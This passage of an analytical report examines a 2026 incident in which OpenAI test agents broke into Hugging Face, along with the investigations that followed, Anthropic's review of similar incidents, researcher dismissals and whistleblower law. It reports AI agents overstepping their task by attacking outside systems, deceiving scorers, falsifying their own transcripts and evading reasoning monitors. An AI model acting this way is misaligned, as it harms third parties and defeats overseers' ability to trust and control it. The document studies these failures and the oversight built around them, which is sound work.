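Hugging Face detected the intruders within days, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system. The disclosure evidently did not implicate OpenAI, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and work out what had happened. It first tried leading developers' models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious software, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It then turned to GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, whose safety grade of D- is lower than those developers' grades. Having several developers gave Hugging Face an alternative, but this benefit has nothing to do with how much effort any of them puts into safety.

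Activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert on 19 July, and staff did not connect it with Hugging Face at first. The next day they found stolen Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had collected. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI would probably have found the damage to its own systems without Hugging Face's help, but Hugging Face's records quickly confirmed that both companies were investigating the same agents.

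OpenAI announced its responsibility a day later. By then Hugging Face had told the public and contacted the FBI, so OpenAI could not count on its role staying secret. The case therefore can't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed a break-in that nobody else had noticed. European law might not have required disclosure, because The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

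The earlier warnings failed for a different reason. People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem since May, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which it used during many training runs but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. So OpenAI could have caught the agents in time without outside help by using its own tools more widely.

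### Six days inside OpenAI

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details about the incident and that OpenAI had promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 28 July, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead or closely review investigations of serious AI incidents. The next day, METR agreed to a much narrower investigation at OpenAI, which began that evening.

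The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises in three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

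- **Payment.** METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.
- **Scope.** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had asked for the one about whether the test itself contributed to the bad behaviour.
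- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms.

The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough or whether its planned remedies would work. They also could not investigate the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete this selection was. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August.

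On their second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were. In a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent to one another, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the transcripts included only three of the agents that had written those 15. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then gathered a much fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts and invited the investigators back on 15 August. This time they could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set.

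The investigators had no power to demand these records, but they could write in their report that most of the evidence was missing, which would have made the report much less useful to OpenAI as proof of openness. The extra records also changed their findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had used it. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors a careful person would have avoided and often accepted an agent's own view of its behaviour. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".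 In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the team did not think the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

The other 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model, which the investigators could not question or test. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers' access too. It may have done this out of caution, but the decision also meant that nobody outside the company could see how the model would behave in a slightly different situation.

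### What each report revealed

OpenAI's 37-page report and the outside investigators' 91-page report came out at the same time on 26 August. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their terms did not allow them to verify it.

The public learned much more about the agents' behaviour from the outside report. About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found at most six cases in which an agent considered warning a person, and none in which one tried to.

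OpenAI's technical report gives the usual explanation of the motive, that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues also corrected this account. They found that the agents had worked out days earlier how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed it would detect their cheating. Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. OpenAI's shorter summary also describes the agents' concern with the scoring.

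A developer can stop theft by hiding the answers better, but it also uses tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If models put this much work into fooling whoever scores them, good test results are weaker evidence of safety.

OpenAI's own report contained most of the information about its failures. It disclosed the 27 June alert and the advice not to stop the test, described the agents' attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and mentioned other companies' services that the agents had reached. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed warnings. The Next Web highlighted OpenAI's further admission that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

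OpenAI itself published the facts most embarrassing to its management, after its terms had kept the outside investigators away from them. It deserves credit for this, but no independent body has confirmed that its list of missed warnings is complete. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it had been brought in to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

OpenAI's report also left out some useful evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it lacked the exact instructions given to the agents, any code, and the real messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference on 5 August. Hugging Face's technical account, published on 29 July, included code and evidence from its systems.

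The reports also left open the most important question for the future, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The outside investigators were not allowed to examine this. OpenAI described the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. METR had some reason to suspect a pattern, because its May report had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists escapes from test environments and attempts to cover up misconduct among them.

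### The cost of being a guest

Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Readers can't tell which passages the concern affected, but it probably favoured gentler wording and less argument over what to remove. It probably affected tone and emphasis more than facts. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, to protect trade secrets, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They stated at the top of the report that, except where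 noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to please the factories that paid them. METR's motive was better, since it wanted more incidents to receive outside scrutiny, but that motive makes the problem harder to solve. Even if a neutral fund had paid for the investigation, METR would still have worried about being invited back. That worry would disappear only if developers could not refuse investigators access.

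Critics argued that the terms left the investigators no real independence. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the evidence, approved the questions and could cut the text. It could then take credit for allowing an independent investigation. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

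METR thought the investigation set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and answered questions at a very busy time. No rule appears to have required any of this. If METR had refused the terms, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for information about the agents, and would probably still have the wrong idea of the agents' motive.

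The critics are right about the incident as a whole, because an investigation that can't examine management, training or safeguards leaves out most of what a developer could be blamed for. But their objection is weaker for the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, because the investigators tested whether their evidence on it was complete, obtained more when it wasn't and described the remaining weaknesses in detail. Cotra herself did not think voluntary arrangements were enough, and told Axios that the industry needed agreed rules, enforced "uniformly and fairly".

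### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first changes before METR's team arrived. On 20 July it began blocking the hacking test and cutting off the agents' routes to the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the unreleased model and models derived from it. The training pause announced in August came later.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring and now requires software to check the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It is writing clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve its restart. It is also training models to report that a task is impossible instead of cheating, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

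OpenAI says METR and Redwood informed its analysis of the agents, but they had no authority to assess its fixes, so most of the increase in safety effort would probably have happened without them. Hugging Face's discovery probably mattered more, because it made it much harder for OpenAI to treat the incident as an internal fault.

The new monitoring seems to have sped up detection. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were on the internet again. It detected the 20 September escape within minutes, though staff were still slow to stop that run.

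### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted its closest rival, Anthropic, to begin reviewing its own hacking tests two days later. Anthropic stopped the tests the same day. By 24 July it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The test environment was connected to the internet, although Anthropic and a testing partner had believed it was closed. Anthropic notified the partner and contacted the organisations on 27 July, then published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

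Anthropic wrote that it started the review in response to OpenAI's announcement, and the dates support this. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed either, so no victim was about to reveal the problem. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July did not prompt the review, even though it described an attack by AI agents. Anthropic acted only after OpenAI, its rival, admitted that the agents had come from a safety test much like Anthropic's own.

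The review also led Anthropic to pause outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, while it added safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). In this case, one developer's honesty brought danger at another to light, and the second developer increased its safety effort within days.

Anthropic followed OpenAI's example, but it also used its July post to explain why its own incidents were less worrying. Claude had used a connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out, and Anthropic considered its own case closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment. In September, after a longer study, Anthropic partly withdrew this defence and concluded that Claude had been biased towards believing its targets were simulated and had acted recklessly. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which kept taking harmful actions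 in reruns even when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude claimed to believe.

METR's investigation of Anthropic influenced the outcome before it had produced any findings. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a group that its July search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also reports that the January case stayed undiscovered until August. Anthropic might eventually have found the gap without METR, but it had already published the results of its first search and had no obvious reason to repeat it.

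Anthropic also gave METR better terms than OpenAI had. The table compares both sets with what METR had asked for on 28 July, as reported by The Decoder:

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days in three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Transcripts | Complete records of the relevant incidents | About 1,300, mostly from one week | Wide access, including records from outside the period of the incidents |
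| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Models | Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Access to the relevant models, under the plan described in July |

Competition over openness may explain some of the difference, but the dates are also consistent with other explanations. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was already discussing an investigation with METR, a day after METR had agreed terms with OpenAI, so it could not have been copying a report that appeared four weeks later. It may have been following OpenAI's decision to let METR investigate, or responding to METR's proposal of 28 July. By the time the agreement was signed, METR had also learned how little it could do in six days, and could have asked for more.

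There is less reason to think the incident made Meta more open. Meta, like Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already given METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information for the May report on 44 incidents. It was therefore willing to let a watchdog examine such behaviour about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

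## Employees who warn, and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Employees know about unreleased models and about tests that managers decided to skip, while outside evaluators see only what the developer shows them. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives described this exchange in an October letter to Altman that cited *The New York Times*.

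OpenAI's newer monitoring software would have given warning of the attack, so the weakness the two employees had found was important. They had found it before any rival, regulator or evaluator did, but had told only the people who had chosen to accept it. The executives' reply is also good evidence that deadlines reduced safety effort, although a developer can have deadlines without a rival.

### What speaking out cost in 2024

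In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. By then, eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

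In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because it covers reports of lawbreaking and many of the dangers they feared were legal. They asked developers for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR would be such an organisation, and contact with it became a central issue in the October 2026 dismissals.

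### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, told The Wall Street Journal that reading METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack was a "holy s—" moment (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). On 8 September he resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

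Coxon told the public what insiders believed, but did not reveal a secret model or an unreported accident. Two senior colleagues quickly backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, though he considered current models relatively low risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that people higher up in AI companies tend to worry more, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

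The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Senators as far apart politically as Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, responded within a day. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the posts with uniting three senators behind one bill, which is still far from becoming law.

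Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. But employees had been asking for a way to slow down since July, and Amodei gave other reasons for the essay. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published it and certainly enlarged its audience, but he is unlikely to have changed Amodei's mind in four days.

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system and that a "kill switch" for dangerous systems would not be enough in the long run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after the office of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that they could face subpoenas, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The hearing forced developers to answer questions in public. It is harder to say whether Coxon increased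 safety effort at Anthropic, because the company was under pressure from many sources when it delayed its next training run in November.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring depends on models writing out their reasoning before they answer. In summer 2026, some researchers feared that developers would switch to designs that reason for longer without writing as much down. A developer that rejected such a design could fall behind one that used it, so these researchers wanted a commitment from the whole industry.

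Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had co-led an influential 2025 paper on the subject, both raised these concerns inside OpenAI. Balesni helped write a proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during that investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had signed the July statement and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing".

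On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal reported that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

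OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond the events the researchers had discussed in public, and denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their contact with an outside evaluator, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports.

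The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. Each described a different explanation:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR, although, as he put it, "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
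- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property.
- **Wang** said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. She said she later opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI's account is plausible. The design of its models is valuable to competitors, so the company had good reason to investigate a leak, and an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish evidence against former staff. Disappearing messages also destroy records that could prove someone's guilt or innocence, though Korbak called them standard security practice in Silicon Valley.

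By the end of October, OpenAI had not publicly identified any information that the three dismissed employees had mishandled. It told The Wall Street Journal that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals and that Wang's access to the mailbox was not itself a problem. This leaves the main offence unexplained. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action led to his dismissal in 2024.

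Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI may have found real violations and punished them more severely because the three were outspoken. To test this, someone would need to know how OpenAI treated quieter employees who broke the same rules, and only OpenAI has that information.

The dismissals could silence other employees, whatever OpenAI's motive. If staff don't know which rule the three broke, their safest choice is to avoid outside evaluators. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in the dispute, but their concern is reasonable. METR's August report relied partly on interviews with staff, and an evaluator learns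 less from people who are worried about their jobs.

### The three requests and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

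Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it meant it, so its later actions are better evidence. In November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, which at least partly meets the first request. OpenAI had promised this before the dismissals, so the letter probably did not cause it, though it may have made the promise harder to abandon. Progress on the second request is doubtful because, in some tests, the model OpenAI released in November was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Clear rules on outside contact would help most with the third request, because employees would no longer have to guess what could get them fired.

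The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer had told the New York hearing that she was not involved in the decision to dismiss the three and that the company had strong policies against retaliation.

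On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details, and that it answered Bonta's subpoenas mostly with public material. If that is true, even a regulator with the power to issue subpoenas may need employees to tell it which records to demand.

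### Which warnings the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends a general whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the act. In the United States, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has had support from both parties since it was introduced in May 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

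| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective workers, as well as contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violations of the AI Act | Security failures that could let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger |
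| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Congress, federal authorities or the employer |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, temporary court orders and legal fees | Temporary relief and compensation under national law, and protection from liability | The job back and double back pay |

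SB 53 partly answers the complaint that many AI dangers are legal. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that a developer ignored its framework is reporting a violation of the law. But the law protects fairly few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number who qualify and weakened other safeguards. Coxon would probably not have qualified, because he trained models rather than assessing their risks and warned the public rather than an authority.

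These laws would probably not protect an employee who talks to a private evaluator such as METR, which is neither a public authority nor the employee's manager. The EU directive protects public disclosures in some circumstances, including when a danger is imminent, but a private conversation is not a public disclosure. The directive does let an employer appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an evaluator to do this, reports made through that channel could be protected.

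Lawmakers have some reason to be cautious, because anyone can claim to be an AI evaluator, including someone who plans to sell secrets to a rival. But METR has people who can judge whether a new model design is dangerous, and an attorney general's office may not. A law could protect conversations with evaluators on an approved list, provided the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential.

Korbak would have a stronger claim under SB 53 if he based it on the warnings he says he gave inside OpenAI rather than on his conversations with METR. He would first have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger, which might be difficult for a concern about future designs. If he then showed that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. A court could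 therefore test the evidence that OpenAI has not made public.

Retaliation is often hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current federal proposals.

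Congress could also weaken employees' current protections. For three years, a draft federal package would override state laws on how developers build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, according to one sponsor's office, the package would bring frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If the final version covered SB 53's whistleblower rules and Congress had not passed the federal whistleblower bill, employees in California could lose protection.

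### What research on corporate fraud suggests

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the company's own management didn't reveal, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator, 7%.

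No single group found most of the frauds, which supports having several kinds of watchdog. The figures cover only exposed frauds, and employees may have known about many others and kept quiet. They had good reason to, because in 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Dyck and colleagues found that rewards made a large difference. Under American law, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This often applies in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no sign that rewards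 led to more frivolous lawsuits.

Rewards may also prevent misconduct. Since the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has been able to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies strongly affected by the new rewards with companies whose employees could already claim rewards under state laws. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the first group relative to the second. For rewards to have this effect, managers only need to expect that someone might report them.

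Reducing the cost of losing a job can also help. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that workers made more complaints to the workplace safety regulator after their state raised unemployment benefits. Physical safety is closer to AI risk than accounting is, but a missing guardrail is much easier to recognise than a model that might deceive its developer.

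Rewards could be too small to persuade AI researchers. Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers part of the fines that New York City collects from AI companies. If California did the same at the SEC's rates, a whistleblower would get between $100,000 and $300,000 from a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. A reward also depends on a fine for a violation, so someone who warns about a danger that breaks no law, before any harm occurs, would get nothing. Protecting employees' shares from their employer would probably help that person more.

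### Whether rivals help by hiring those who leave

A rival that hires safety researchers can make it less risky for employees to speak out, much as unemployment benefits do. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so an OpenAI researcher can look for work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind without leaving San Francisco. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he publicly criticised OpenAI. If there had been only one frontier developer, he might have had to leave the field or keep quiet.

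This protection is weaker for someone whose employer has accused them of mishandling secrets. Other developers have secrets too, and may not want to hire that person even if the accusation is false. OpenAI has not explained what the three researchers did, which makes it harder for them to clear their names with a new employer.

A new job at a rival can also give a critic new reasons to keep quiet, such as shares in the company and another confidentiality agreement. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought Anthropic was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He raised his concerns with managers there and considered a safety job at the company, but decided that even that job would make him "complicit in the race". He criticised both companies publicly only when he left Anthropic. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner had all left the developers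 when they warned the New York City Council. But Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon's warning while they still worked at Anthropic, so a developer can tolerate public criticism from its own staff.

Critics can work at independent organisations instead of joining another developer. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, and METR has hired Greenblatt. But a researcher at METR may still have limited access to the most important information. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes some subjects, including the designs of Anthropic's models. An Anthropic employee who worried, as Balesni and Korbak did, that a new design would hide a model's reasoning might therefore not be free to explain the design to METR.

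## Who chooses, pays and admits the auditors of AI developers

METR's access at Anthropic has limits because Anthropic granted it voluntarily, and the same is true of most outside evaluators' access to developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. Developers often give evaluators just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do.

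The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, and Apollo Research looks for deception. An employee of Transluce, another nonprofit, chairs the evaluators' industry group. Faculty, a commercial evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Government bodies such as Britain's AISI also test models, but they too usually need the developer's cooperation to do so before release.

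### METR's money and its ties to developers

METR's funding has grown quickly. It received about $17 million through a 2024 grant programme, according to *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024). METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its three main lines of work could each use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

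That is a lot for a nonprofit but very little compared with a developer's budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and at that rate $71 million would have covered about five days. METR lists at least 25 technical staff, while Glass.ai counted 373 people working full time on safety at four developers.

More money would let METR hire more people, but it wouldn't get them into a developer's offices or remove every conflict of interest. METR gets most of its income from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. But it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some METR employees have close friends or partners at the companies.

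Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from checking Anthropic if it had to follow the independence rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as having a conflict of interest. The comparison is fair, but accountancy has far more qualified people to choose from. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise to evaluate AI has probably crossed paths with the people who build it.

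Developers have some reason to fear that secrets could leak through evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". The estimate covered models up to 15 July, including one that Anthropic does not plan to release. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

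Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the estimate with eight claims, which amount to several lines of defence:

- **Ability.** The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly.
- **Alignment.** Anthropic knows of some misalignment but expects little harm from it. It considers severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour and has escaped notice very unlikely, and expects little harm from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
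- **Safeguards.** Monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic knows about or from the situational kind. Against the hidden, pervasive kind, Anthropic considers this only "somewhat likely".

The remaining claims are that Anthropic has thought of the important dangers and that nobody is likely to have deliberately built misalignment into a model.

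The safeguards are weakest against hidden, pervasive misalignment, so Anthropic's case depends heavily on showing that the models don't have it. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards.

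The difference matters for the next model because good alignment training or monitoring might keep working as models improve, while a model's lack of ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without access to its systems or staff. That version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public learned of this concern but could not examine the examples behind it.

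Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. It commented on the draft, and METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method without changing its conclusions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team much deeper access. It may have seen the criticism by then, but it had promised such access in September.

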